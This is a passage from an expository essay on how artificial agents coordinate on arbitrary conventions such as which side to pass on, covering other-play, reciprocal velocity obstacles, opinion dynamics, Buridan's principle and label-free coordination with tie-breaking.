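| With relabelled partners | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ordinary agent guesses among the five levers it knows, so in training it matches its partner one time in five in the first round and always in the second. In the test, it fails to copy the five partners whose levers are new to it. The other agent matches slightly less often in the first round because it guesses among ten levers, but it has learned the general rule of copying whatever its partner just did.

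In Hanabi, the gains were smaller but consistent. The partners were 13 self-play agents trained using the Simplified Action Decoder. The agent trained with some of them and was tested with the rest.

| Number of training partners | Ordinary training | With relabelled partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| 11 | 14.69 | 16.34 |

Some of the improvement came from caution, as agents trained with relabelling gave fewer colour hints, which could mean anything to an unfamiliar partner. This hurt their results with partners trained by off-belief learning, who take a colour hint at face value and need one for about 65% of the cards they play. Agents that had trained with the self-play agents did significantly worse with those partners than they would have without relabelling.

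The first round of each lever-pulling match is the most worrying for the passing game, because an agent ready for either convention still has to see something before it knows which applies. If the first thing it sees is a vehicle coming straight at it, it has a one in two chance of choosing the matching side. Ravi Hammond and colleagues' method therefore suits a car that can watch the traffic before pulling out better than two machines that meet on an empty path.

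### When a few agents refuse to learn

A population of learners follows whoever doesn't learn. Suppose a share c of agents always keep left, and all the others look at three recent choices, picked at random, and copy the majority. If x is the share of recent choices that were left, the chance that at least two of three were left is 3x² − 2x³, so the next share will be

c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³).

Suppose everyone starts on the right except the stubborn agents, who always keep left. If 10% are stubborn, the share of left choices rises to one in six and stays there, but if 12% are stubborn, it rises until everyone keeps left. The tipping point is exactly one ninth when agents look at three choices, rises to about 16.5% when they look at five, and approaches a half with very large samples.

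This is a simplified version of Young's model, without mistakes or geography, and real thresholds will differ. But it shows one way the advice to observe and conform can go wrong. If a company put a large number of left-keeping robots on pavements where people keep right, the robots would cause collisions, and agents that learn from what they see would start to keep left too. As the population switched sides, it would pass through the point where half of all meetings clash. Young notes that in small, close-knit groups a single prominent person may be able to shift a norm.

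Longer memories protect against this but make agents slower to adapt. An agent that averages over years of observations will ignore a stubborn minority, but it would also have kept driving on the left in Stockholm on 3 September 1967, the day Sweden switched to the right. Some conventions change by announcement, and an agent has to be able to act on the announcement without waiting for evidence to accumulate.

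### Where two conventions meet

The main objection to learning local conventions is that it makes each population more uniform but leaves the differences between populations in place. In the naming experiment, people on the ring matched their neighbours almost perfectly except at the borders, where they kept failing to match. Young calls this pattern local conformity and global diversity, and his theory predicts it for any communities that rarely interact. Shalizi, in *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, a review of Young's 1998 book, adds that occasional contact between distant agents leaves the stable conventions largely unchanged. The layout of the population determines how long each convention lasts and how likely connected regions are to have different ones.

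Lewis Hammond and colleagues put two such populations on one road in a driving experiment, pairing a language model tuned on American rules for emergency vehicles with one tuned on Indian rules. The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, and the untuned models failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small, but the gap is far too wide to be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 62% to 88% for the tuned pair and from about 1% to 17% for the untuned models.

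Every run used the same pair of conflicting rules and the same old model, GPT-3.5, which limits the result more than the small sample does. The study also measured delayed ambulances, not crashes. If both models had always followed their rules, and any disagreement had blocked the road in every scene, the failure rate should have been close to 100%. It was lower, so either the models didn't always follow the rules they had learned or some scenes left enough room for the ambulance anyway. Models that follow their rules more reliably might therefore delay ambulances more often.

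Hammond and colleagues classify such cases as miscoordination, in which agents fail despite sharing a goal, and they complain that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. The American and Indian models would each have got full marks in a test on their own country's roads.

An Indian driver who arrives in Chicago switches to pulling over to the right. A car can do the same. It can get its location from satellite positioning or from its developer, then look up the local rule. The models in the experiment had learned which side to pull over to, but not where that rule applied. If both had followed the instruction "use the rule of the country you are in", they would have pulled over to the same side, even if they came from different makers and had never encountered each other's home roads.

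I find this reply convincing for roads. It replaces many conflicting conventions with one, that the place determines the rule, and drivers already accept it almost everywhere. But each car must know very reliably which country it is in. If two cars each have an independent 1% chance of using the wrong country's rule, they will disagree in about 2% of their meetings.

The reply is weaker where the place has no rule of its own. Moussaïd and colleagues warn planners about crowds from several countries, such as those at international sports events, because the visitors prefer to pass each other on different sides. Nobody has decided whose preference applies. A newcomer who watches such a crowd may find no majority to join, and software agents that meet online may have no country whose rule they could follow.

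An agent could then try to find out where its partner comes from and adopt the partner's convention. This works if only one of them does it. Suppose a British walker who normally keeps left meets a French walker who normally keeps right, and each switches to the other's custom. The Briton keeps right, the French walker keeps left, and they collide, just as they would have if neither had known anything about the other. They benefit from what they know only if one adapts and the other carries on as usual. That is a differing problem, and nothing either of them learned at home determines which one should adapt.

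## The case for settling the matter during the encounter

The British and French walkers who adopt each other's customs still have a few steps left before they collide. According to the fifth view, agents can settle the matter in that time by watching each other, signalling or tossing coins until they are on compatible sides. They don't need to have shared a law, a training method or a home country beforehand. People in corridors do this every day, mostly without noticing.

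The payoff table for the passing game gives each agent one choice, and both choose at the same time. A real approach lasts several seconds, which leaves room for several choices. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*, identify games in which players can't guarantee a match in a single round but can reach one over several rounds by following a suitable protocol. How many rounds fit into an approach depends on the agents' speed and how soon they see each other.

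### Tossing coins until the sides match

Suppose that in each round both agents pick a side at random and show it by leaning that way. As soon as their choices match, they keep to them. The chance that they are still clashing after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, as it was for the robots tossing coins at the narrow gap. On average they need only two rounds, but safety depends on the rare encounters that take much longer:

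| Accepted risk of still clashing | Rounds | Time at half a second a round | Distance at a closing speed of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 s | 15 m |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 10 s | 30 m |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 15 s | 45 m |

Two people walking briskly towards each other close at about 3 m/s, so 20 rounds of half a second each would use about 30 metres, which is longer than many corridors. Two cars that each travel at 50 km/h would need nearly 280 metres for the same 20 rounds. The distance depends mostly on the length of a round. If the cars could exchange their tosses by radio every hundredth of a second, 20 rounds would use less than six metres.

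A fair coin works even if only one agent tosses it, because a random choice matches any partner half the time. A biased coin can be faster or much slower, depending on the partner. If both agents lean right 90% of the time, they clash in only 18% of rounds, and the chance that they are still clashing falls below one in a million after nine rounds, or 13.5 metres. If one leans right and the other left, each 90% of the time, they clash in 82% of rounds and need 70 rounds, or 105 metres, to get there.

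At a gap wide enough for only one robot, the tosses also have to be independent. Two robots that start their random-number generators from the same value will get the same sequence of tosses. This does no harm in the passing game, but at the gap both robots would go or both would wait every time.

A deterministic program has more trouble because, after a clash, one agent must switch sides and the other must stay, as with the two walkers. A failed attempt at a matching problem therefore leaves the agents with a differing problem. They can both see one difference between them, since one chose its own right and the other its own left. They could follow the rule that whoever chose left switches, but that is "keep right" applied one round late, and they would have to share it in advance.

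### Using the first match as a precedent

Once the agents have matched by accident, they have a reason to prefer one option. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed how players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when they are unsure how their partners will choose among several equally good solutions. In some of their examples, players use a precedent as a focal point to reach and then maintain coordination. Players may even take an option that pays less than another whatever their partner does, because it could set a useful precedent.

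*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) sets out the resulting strategies for small games. With three unlabelled options, the best plan is for players who fail to match to both move to the unused option, as in Muglich and colleagues' three-lever test. This is the only optimal plan that treats unlabelled options alike, so two strangers who each look for the best plan will find the same one.

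With two options, the players toss coins until they match. They can then repeat the choice that matched, or alternate, with both keeping right at one meeting and both keeping left at the next. Either plan gives a perfect score from then on. Goyal and Janssen object that a player has no way of knowing which plan the partner has in mind. If one repeats and the other alternates, they clash in the next round. "Do what worked last time" is therefore also a convention, and the precedent helps only if the players already share it. The same difficulty arises with four options, and with six or more.

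This objection matters little within a single encounter. A robot that has already moved right would have to cross back in front of its partner to alternate, so hardly any designer would build one that did. But the objection does matter for agents that meet repeatedly, because "the same as last time" can have two meanings. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with two players whose languages divide up the options differently, so each can accuse the other of having changed.

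A more ordinary case is two robots passing each other in a corridor. Yesterday robot A went north and robot B went south, and each kept to its own right, which put A by the east wall and B by the west wall. Today they meet on the way back, with A heading south and B heading north. If A has stored the precedent as "keep to your own right" and B has stored it as "keep to the west wall", both take the west wall and collide, although each has repeated what it did yesterday.

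More evidence doesn't always remove the doubt. In another of Goyal and Janssen's examples, a player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, while its partner makes the same choice every round. The player had given some probability to a switch in each round, but none to the partner never switching. It therefore still expects the partner to switch next time, however long the run lasts, and the two never match.

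People cope with simple versions of such games. Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An experimental investigation of optimal learning in coordination games*, found evidence of optimal learning when they limited the mental effort the task required and the information players had. Irrelevant information and a more complex task could both interfere with this learning. Even when only one strategy was optimal, players didn't necessarily use it. A designer can program a robot with the optimal strategy, but should be cautious about assuming that a human partner will follow it.

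### How robots share the work of avoiding each other

Robots can use their movements instead of coins. In a common approach, each robot senses its surroundings, adjusts its velocity and senses again, many times a second. The calculation often uses a velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would take robot A into robot B if B continued on its present course. For round robots with positions p_A and p_B and radii r_A and r_B, a velocity v belongs to the set if there is some future time t > 0 at which

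|t(v − v_B) − (p_B − p_A)| < r_A + r_B.

Here v_B is B's current velocity, and the bars stand for distance. A avoids all the velocities in this set and chooses, from the rest, the one that takes it most directly towards its goal.

This works well when B is a passive object, but badly when B makes the same calculation about A. Suppose both robots have a radius of 17 cm and approach head-on from 3 metres apart, each moving at 0.5 m/s. To miss each other, they need to change their relative velocity by at least 1 × 0.34/3, or about 0.11 m/s.

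1. Each robot assumes that the other will hold its course, so each makes the whole correction by itself. If both swerve right, they have together changed their relative velocity by twice the necessary amount.
2. Each now finds that the other's swerve is enough to prevent a collision. The straight route to the goal looks safe again, and both robots return to it.
3. They are back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

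In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha propose that each robot make half the correction by averaging its current velocity with one outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot swerves by just under 0.06 m/s, and neither can return to its old course, because the other's half alone would not prevent a collision. ORCA, a widely used later method, divides the correction in the same way.

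The division doesn't have to be equal. Van den Berg's team allows one robot to take any share of the correction and the other to take the rest, which is useful when one of them has priority. But the shares must add up to 100%. If two makers each decide that their own robot should make 30% of the correction, the pair makes only 60% of it and stays on a collision course.

Half-corrections also have to point the right way. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots will pass on the same side if each makes the smallest change to its current velocity that takes it outside the other's reciprocal velocity obstacle. The geometry is symmetrical, so if the smallest change for A is u, the smallest change for B is −u. Because the robots face each other, these opposite changes make both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. But in an exact head-on meeting, swerving right and swerving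 left are equally small changes. The proof doesn't determine which one each robot makes, so they still have to match their choices, as in the passing game.

### The reciprocal dance

In the cycle described above, the robots may swing back and forth even if they agree on a side from the start. Disagreeing causes a different problem. If a northbound robot swerves to its right and a southbound one to its left, both move east at the same speed. Their relative velocity hasn't changed, so they are still on a collision course and have to correct again.

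Roboticists call this the reciprocal dance. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, describes it as an oscillating deadlock in which two people have room to pass each other but can't, because they keep choosing incompatible actions. His proposed remedy is meant for car safety systems.

*The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, explains why sharing the correction doesn't prevent the dance. The proof that robots will pass on the same side assumes that each one stays as close as possible to its current velocity. But to reach its goal, a robot has to stay close to the velocity that leads there, which can differ from its current one. A third robot may also block the smallest correction. In extreme cases, the dance can go on forever.

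Their solution requires a larger correction to pass on one side than on the other. Each robot checks whether its current velocity lies to the right or left of the centre line of the reciprocal velocity obstacle. If it lies to the right, the robot can pass on the right by making half the correction, but to pass on the left it must make the whole correction, as if the other robot had full priority. Even a slight lean to the right therefore gives the robot a clear reason to keep right. By symmetry, the other robot's velocity lies on the corresponding side, so it has the same reason to keep right. Robots can still pass on the wrong side, but they no longer get stuck there.

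The remaining case is an exact tie, which the published procedure settles only implicitly. It has one branch for velocities to the right of the centre line and another for everything else, so it treats a robot exactly on the line as if it leaned left. Two copies of the program will therefore agree. A programmer who tested for "left" first would get the opposite result while still following the paper's explanation of the method. Exact ties are rare, but robots very close to the centre line can also disagree when their sensors give slightly different readings.

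Snape and colleagues tested the hybrid method on five iRobot Create machines. The robots started on a circle, and each had to cross to the opposite point. Their paths wobbled when they used ordinary velocity obstacles. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, reciprocal dances made the early parts of the paths uneven. The hybrid method produced smooth paths throughout.

The test is encouraging, but it used only one kind of robot and one program. An overhead camera located all five robots to within a centimetre, so they based their decisions on the same measurements. In simulation, crowding increased collisions from 0.18 per time step when 100 virtual agents crossed a circle to about 15 with 1,000 in the same circle. This happened because some agents had no safe velocity left.

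### Making a slight lean grow

The hybrid method relies on small differences between the agents' positions and velocities. Researchers on robot swarms use similar methods. Bandettini, Luporini and Viglietta (2011), in *A Survey on Open Problems for Mobile Robots*, describe an algorithm in which robots without names choose as leader the one nearest the centre of the smallest circle that encloses them all. If several are equally near and the algorithm can't break the tie, it fails. The survey also reports a proof that no deterministic program can guarantee that two such robots will meet at one point, even if they remember everything they have seen.

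Exact ties are rare in a real corridor, so the practical problem is to turn a very small difference into a prompt decision that both agents share. A family of methods called nonlinear opinion dynamics does this by giving each agent a leaning that feeds on itself. Let x be one agent's leaning and y the other's, with positive numbers for "own right" and negative ones for "own left". Each agent estimates its partner's leaning from how the partner moves. In a simple version, the leanings change according to

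dx/dt = −x + tanh(k(x + y))
dy/dt = −y + tanh(k(x + y)).

The first term pulls an agent back to neutral, and the second pushes it towards the side the pair favours overall. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, which keeps the leanings from growing without limit. The number k sets how strongly the agents respond.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between the leanings always fades. Adding them shows what happens to their sum, s = x + y:

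ds/dt = −s + 2 tanh(ks), which is close to (2k − 1)s when s is small.

If k is below 1/2, the sum fades as well, and both agents stay undecided. If k is above 1/2, even the smallest shared lean grows until both agents commit to the same side. A designer can keep k low while the path is clear, so the robot doesn't swerve for no reason, and raise it when someone approaches.

If one agent leans right by 0.3 and the other leans left by 0.2, the net leaning is 0.1 to the right, so the agent with the weaker preference gives way and both end up keeping right. An agent using this method also adapts to a partner that ignores it. If the partner is already firmly on its own left, the agent's leaning will move left too. The method needs no rule about which side is better.

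Settling the matter during the encounter requires the agents to measure leanings on the same scale. A maker who wanted its robots to get their way could have them exaggerate every slight preference, and the partner would always yield. If both makers did this, both robots would be slow to give way. If the leanings are exactly opposite, say 0.3 and −0.3, they sum to zero. The disagreement fades, no shared leaning replaces it, and the agents return to the middle of the path, facing each other.

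### Signals that a stranger can read

An agent that hides its intention until the last moment leaves its partner nothing to respond to. A robot could show early which side it will take by moving there, turning its head or camera toward that side, or switching on a light. Movement is the easiest of these to interpret, because the partner can see which side the robot is already on.

A light has no such built-in meaning. If an approaching robot lights a lamp on its left, it may mean "I am moving to my left" or "pass me on this side", which call for opposite responses. The lamp is as ambiguous as the bulb in the pet game. Car drivers can rely on indicators because they have all learned the same code. Even with a clear signal, if both robots signal at once and their choices conflict, one of them still has to give way.

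Benintendi and colleagues use a five-card game to show where other-play fails. They note that people in such a game would look at the card they intended to choose and follow each other's gaze until they settled on one. Their method, MATE, gives trained agents a comparable ability.

In the card game, two agents must pick the same card out of five. There are seven rounds of deliberation, in which each agent points to cards, followed by one private choice. The pair scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The agents don't see each other's pointing. With MATE, each instead receives a map of where its partner's network was directing its visual attention one step earlier. The method has three parts:

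- During training, other-play relabels the colours and positions of the cards separately for each agent. The program translates the partner's attention map into the receiver's own layout.
- The partner's map enters the network as an extra layer of the image, so an agent can respond to it while the game is going on.
- An additional training objective rewards an agent for directing its attention to the objects its partner will attend to next. An object detector supplies the list of relevant objects, which here are the five cards.

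The experimenters trained each method with 48 random seeds. Matching by chance would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | Matches with own partner | Matches with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | about 100% | about 20% |
| Other-play | about 20% | about 20% |
| Earlier joint-attention method | about 100% | about 20% |
| MATE | 87% | 82% |

The earlier method also rewarded agents for attending to the same thing, but agents from different runs had learned to use their attention in incompatible ways. Even an extremely large entropy bonus didn't help agents that hadn't trained together.

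Benintendi and colleagues then removed the parts of MATE one at a time. Agents without other-play matched their own partners perfectly but matched strangers only by chance. Agents without the partner's map did no better than other-play. Agents without the objective that ties attention to the cards again did no better than chance, although they still received each other's maps. Receiving a partner's map is evidently not enough if the agents have no common way to interpret it.

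The method also helped in two larger games, with 12 seeds each. In one, two agents had to pick up the same apple together. MATE agents scored 0.446 with strangers and 0.460 with their own partners, while self-play agents scored 0.229 and 0.356. In a cooking game where the agents could often see little of each other's surroundings, MATE scored 132 with strangers and other-play scored 117. The best entropy bonus setting scored 125, with an uncertainty of about 14, so MATE's lead over that setting could be luck.

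The 82% in the card game is a large improvement on 20%, but agents that could see where their partners pointed would do better by tossing coins. Each would start with a random card and, after any mismatch, toss a coin to choose between its own card and its partner's, which would give them an even chance of matching on the next try. With seven rounds and a final choice, they would fail with probability 0.8 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.6%. MATE agents had to learn how to use their channel, whereas the coin-tossers follow instructions. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing what the partner intends, and that a simple published protocol could make better use of that information.

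MATE's channel would be hard to reproduce between agents from different companies, because it gives each agent direct access to part of the other's internal computation, in a format that both networks share because they have the same design. Even the "strangers" were trained with the same method, using different random seeds. Benintendi and colleagues did not test human partners, who would have no attention map to transmit.

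An 18% failure rate is also too high when a crash is much worse than stopping. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a safe pass and −10 for a crash, matching 82% of the time averages about −0.95, compared with 0.2 for stopping. Unlike a real robot, agents in the card game can't decline to choose when they notice that their attention has failed to converge.

### Why nobody can promise a decision in time

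In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that a better design can't remove the remaining risk. The name comes from a puzzle about an ass that stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The principle is that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs cannot be made within a bounded time.

The argument assumes only continuity, meaning that a small change in where the ass starts makes only a small change in where it is at any later time. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. As the starting point moves gradually from one bale to the other, the ass's position at a fixed deadline must also move gradually from one bale to the other. So for some starting points, the ass is still between the bales at the deadline. A later deadline shrinks this range of starting points but never eliminates it.

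Lamport applies the principle to Alice and Bob, who are walking towards each other and have to choose a side. From Alice's position, Bob is like a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. If Bob starts far enough to either side, he passes on that side, so from some starting point in between he heads straight for her. Since both can stop, they won't collide, but they could take arbitrarily long to get past each other. An aircraft can't stop, and Lamport shows that for some starting positions it must hit an obstacle in its path, even though it can climb or dive as well as turn.

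Most people who hear the argument suggest a way out. A default such as "if you can't decide, go right" fails because the agent must then decide whether it is unable to decide, which is another discrete decision based on continuous input. Another suggestion is that random vibration will always tip the balance. Lamport replies that noise prevents anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but if the ball's starting position is random, noise is as likely to keep it up as to knock it down.

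A fixed rule to keep right removes the decision only if it has no exceptions. Lamport's driver won't go to the right of a tree that stands at the right-hand edge of the road, so for some position of the tree, the driver has to decide whether the rule applies. The principle also applies to coin tosses. The result of a toss may be discrete, but each agent still has to judge from continuous movement whether its partner has gone right or left.

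Computer designers met this problem in circuits that must determine which of two signals arrived first, or whether one has arrived at all. For years, many of them didn't believe that a circuit meant to give 0 or 1 could stay in between. Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result. The solution was to give the circuit more time. The probability that a well-designed circuit still has not settled on a value falls exponentially with time, so a short extra delay can make this kind of failure much rarer than other faults.

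The same is true of the opinion equations. If k is 1.5 and the unit of time is half a second, a small shared lean grows at a rate of 4 per second, so it grows tenfold in about 0.58 seconds. If initial leans are spread evenly around zero, the chance that the agents are still undecided falls by a factor of ten every 0.58 seconds, or every 1.7 metres at a closing speed of 3 m/s. Reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 5 more metres, compared with 15 metres for coin tosses at half a second a round.

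The growth rate in this example is an assumption; the real rate depends on how quickly each robot can sense and respond to the other's movement. An unusual partner could also make the decision take longer than calculated. Lamport reports that a test circuit designed to find points of indecision can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. A robot that countered each of its partner's leanings with an equal and opposite one might delay the partner similarly, whether by design or because of a programming error.

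Where agents can see each other from far away, taking extra time does little harm, because they can start leaning long before they need to pass. Around a blind corner, they may first see each other at 3 metres. At the same closing speed, they have one second, enough for two coin tosses, and in one encounter out of four they will still be on conflicting sides when that time runs out.

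## Can agents share a method without sharing an arbitrary choice?

The five views disagree about how much developers must settle before their agents meet. Those who train agents to avoid arbitrary choices hope that sharing a training method is enough. Those who favour fixed rules reply that any method will leave some arbitrary choice open, and somebody will have to make it for everyone. Treutlein and colleagues formalised this dispute in 2021, and their results support much of the reply.

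### A game between developers

When Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, they assumed that developers could share a learning algorithm but no names for the options. They left "no names" informal. Treutlein and colleagues define it through a game whose players are the developers themselves:

1. Each developer gets a copy of the same problem, with the names of its states, actions, observations and agents shuffled at random.
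2. Each runs a learning algorithm on that copy, which trains a complete team.
3. Each keeps one member of the team and discards the rest.
4. A referee translates the remaining agents back into the original problem and lets them play together. Every developer receives their average score.

This is the label-free coordination game. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that scores highest when recommended to all the developers.

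The shuffling may swap the names of the options for only one agent in a developer's copy of the problem. The two agents then succeed by choosing different names, though in another developer's copy they may succeed by choosing the same name. An instruction such as "take option 1" is therefore useless, and the agents can rely only on the structure of the problem.

### Two levers, two rounds

Other-play can fail in a game with only two levers. Two agents each pull a lever, see which one the other pulled, and then pull again. In each round they gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. This is the passing game played twice, with a point lost for each crash.

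Without labels, neither agent can favour a lever in round one, so both toss a coin and match half the time. After a mismatch, they can't do better than toss again. Suppose each agent keeps its lever with probability p, which is the same for both because they are interchangeable. They match only if exactly one switches, and the chance of that, 2p(1 − p), is at most 1/2.

After a match, there is one lever that both have pulled and one that neither has. The agents can now be sure of matching again, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan earns on average

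½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½.

But if one agent repeats and the other switches, every match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, and the average is

½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat after a match** | ½ | −½ |
| **Switch after a match** | −½ | ½ |

This is the same problem as the passing game, but with plans instead of sides. Goyal and Janssen found the same difficulty with precedents, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play doesn't avoid it.

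Other-play uses the same shuffled names in both rounds of a game, so an agent that repeats its choice still repeats it, and an agent that switches still switches. Both plans therefore still score ½, the highest score possible under other-play. The argument that other-play is the best possible method does not cover this tie, because it assumes that only one policy has the highest score.

If a share r of developers end up with "repeat", two strangers score ½ − 2r(1 − r) on average. At r = ½ this is zero, the same as they would get by tossing coins in both rounds. In the team's experiment, 320 training runs of other-play split 51% to 49% between the two plans.

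Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such ties also explain much of the gap between other-play agents' Hanabi scores with their own partners and with strangers. Muglich and colleagues later closed most of that gap by using a wider class of symmetries, which fits this explanation.

### One random network for everybody

The cure that Treutlein and colleagues propose is other-play with tie-breaking. All developers rank the tied policies in the same way and keep the one at the top. The ranking must have a single winner, and it must give the same result whatever names a developer's copy uses. In the experiments it worked as follows:

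1. The developer trains several policies with other-play.
2. Each policy plays 2,048 games, and a program records the actions and rewards.
3. The program removes the names. The first lever to appear in a record becomes 0, and the next new one becomes 1.
4. A neural network with random weights, which nobody ever trains, converts each record into a number. All developers use the same network.
5. The developer keeps the policy with the highest average number.

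In the two-lever game, a match followed by "repeat" gives the record 0, 0, 0, 0, and a match followed by "switch" gives 0, 0, 1, 1. Games that begin with a mismatch look the same under both plans. The ranking therefore depends only on which record happens to get the larger number, so the developers are in effect sharing one arbitrary choice.

Even if the developers shared a random seed for training, that wouldn't be enough. The shuffled names change the data that the algorithm learns from, so the same seed could produce "repeat" on one copy and "switch" on another.

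Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free problem. Because the names are shuffled at random, the agents from any shared algorithm behave, on average, like a policy that treats symmetric options alike. No such policy can beat the best other-play score. The ranking lets developers reach that score, because they all keep equivalent policies. No developer can gain by changing algorithm alone, either. (The proof covers a slightly more elaborate ranking, which also takes the description of the problem into account.)

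The team trained 320 policies for each of two games and divided each set into ten groups of 32. Each group represented one developer, who applied the ranking to some or all of the policies in that group. The team repeated this with 20 different ranking networks.

| Policies each developer ranked | Average with strangers, two-lever game | Average with strangers, asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (other-play alone) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
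| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Theoretical best | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Eight policies are enough in the two-lever game because a developer misses the favoured plan only if all eight are of the other kind, which happens about one time in 256.

### When the optimal answer looks wrong

The asymmetric game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the pair scores 1 if both agents pull lever A or both pull lever B, and −1 otherwise. In the last round, only one agent's choice counts, and pulling lever C earns a point. This task makes the agents distinguishable, so they can take different roles. After a mismatch in round one, one particular agent can change levers while the other stays. The pair then always matches in round two. It averages 0 points in round one and scores 1 in each of the other rounds, for an average total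 of 2.

The game doesn't determine which agent should change, or whether the pair should repeat or switch after a match, so four incompatible plans tie for the best score. Without the ranking, strangers averaged 0.90 points. They could have had 1 point by tossing coins to choose between A and B for two rounds and then taking the certain point in the third.

Treutlein and colleagues would prefer the agents to repeat after a match and toss coins after a mismatch. This plan earns only 1.5 points, but nobody has to decide which agent gives way. An algorithm that is optimal in the label-free problem can never learn it, since developers who share a ranking can get 2 points. The team concludes that the formal problem rewards the wrong thing, because researchers wanted agents that coordinate without arbitrary agreements, and the best solution is an arbitrary agreement about the weights of a random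 network.

They therefore propose a revised setting in which developers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not random seeds, parameters or code. Each developer then writes a program independently and trains an agent on a problem that nobody knew in advance.

The tie-breaking method is still useful where an authority exists. The authority would have to publish a network only once, and agents could then use it to break ties in many different problems. They would not need shared names for the actions, which Boutilier's dictionary ordering requires.

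Even the published network can't help two agents that meet only once. After the program removes the names, "both kept right" and "both kept left" leave the same record, 0, 0, so every ranking network gives them the same number. The theorem still holds, but the best score agents can get in the passing game without labels is one safe pass in two. Agents can use a ranking to choose between patterns of behaviour, such as repeating and switching, but to choose a side they need a name or some other difference between the sides that both recognise.

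### Too many symmetries or too few

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten proposed criteria for selecting a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game. One requirement is that renaming the players or their options must not change the solution.

Treutlein and colleagues compare this theory with other-play in a game with ten levers, again over two rounds, with 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The best label-free policy in this game is unique. Agents that match in round one can repeat their choice, but they can't reliably switch to the same new lever because nothing distinguishes the other nine. Agents that don't match choose at random between the two levers they just pulled. Round one averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. In round two, the pair gains 1 point after a match and averages zero after a mismatch,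 so the average total is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory does worse here. Applying it requires treating a player in round two as a separate decision-maker for each possible history, each with its own ten levers. The levers in round two can then be renamed independently of those in round one. Because the payoffs in round two don't depend on what happened earlier, this renaming counts as a symmetry, and "the same lever again" no longer means anything. The agents must choose at random in both rounds, for an average of −1.6. By the same reasoning, such players could never learn what each other's messages mean.

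So this theory includes so many symmetries that the agents can't learn from a success, while other-play includes so few that it still allows incompatible plans. Treutlein and colleagues hope for a definition in between. Muglich and colleagues' wider class of symmetries is a step in that direction.

With two levers, though, no definition of symmetry can determine whether the agents should repeat or switch. If the definition treats "repeat" and "switch" as equivalent, the agents have to toss a coin in round two and score zero on average. If it treats them as different, both remain available, and developers still have to choose one on some basis other than symmetry.

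Symmetric solutions are also hard to compute. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that identifying a game's symmetries is about as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. For games in which all players share one payoff, finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is as hard as a standard class of gradient-descent problems. Faster methods exist for special cases, such as games with a vast number of known symmetries. But a fast method for finding one symmetric equilibrium wouldn't ensure that two developers found the same one. For example, "repeat" and "switch" are both equilibria of the two-lever game that respect all its symmetries.

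### Is "repeat what worked" an arbitrary choice?

Most people would probably say that agents should repeat a choice that has just succeeded. Haller and Crawford used such precedents as focal points. Treutlein and colleagues also find "repeat" the more reasonable plan, and suggest that developers might all select it because they share a preference for simplicity. If so, developers would need to share only that general preference.

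The best argument for "repeat" is that it works with any number of levers, while "switch" picks out a single lever only when there are exactly two. This gives a developer who needs one rule for many unknown problems a reason to choose "repeat" that doesn't depend on what other developers have agreed. The reason isn't conclusive, because "switch if there are two levers and repeat if there are more" is also a complete rule, but that rule is more complicated and few developers would think of it first.

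The experiments give no evidence that machines will treat "repeat" as simpler without help. Other-play produced the two plans about equally often in the two-lever game. In the asymmetric game, about 64% of policies repeated after a match, so 46% of pairs would still disagree. Only four of the 20 random ranking networks ranked "repeat" above "switch". If each network were equally likely to favour either plan, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 85 times, so the design of the networks may itself favour "switch". A developer who wants "repeat" will have to write that preference into the program.

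Goyal and Janssen doubt that simplicity can settle the matter even in principle. They adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the options "top" and "bottom". The other uses "tottom", which means top until a certain time and bottom afterwards, and "bop", which means the reverse. If the players match for the first time on top just before that time, each then follows the simplest rule in its own language, which is to repeat its last choice. One repeats "top" and the other repeats "tottom", which now means bottom, so they fail to match.

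This objection is weak for a robot standing at a lever, because staying at the same lever means the same thing in any language. It is stronger when the agents and their surroundings change between meetings. The two corridor robots remembered the same safe pass differently, one as "own right" and the other as "west wall". Both descriptions were simple and used ordinary words, so the objection does not depend on invented ones.

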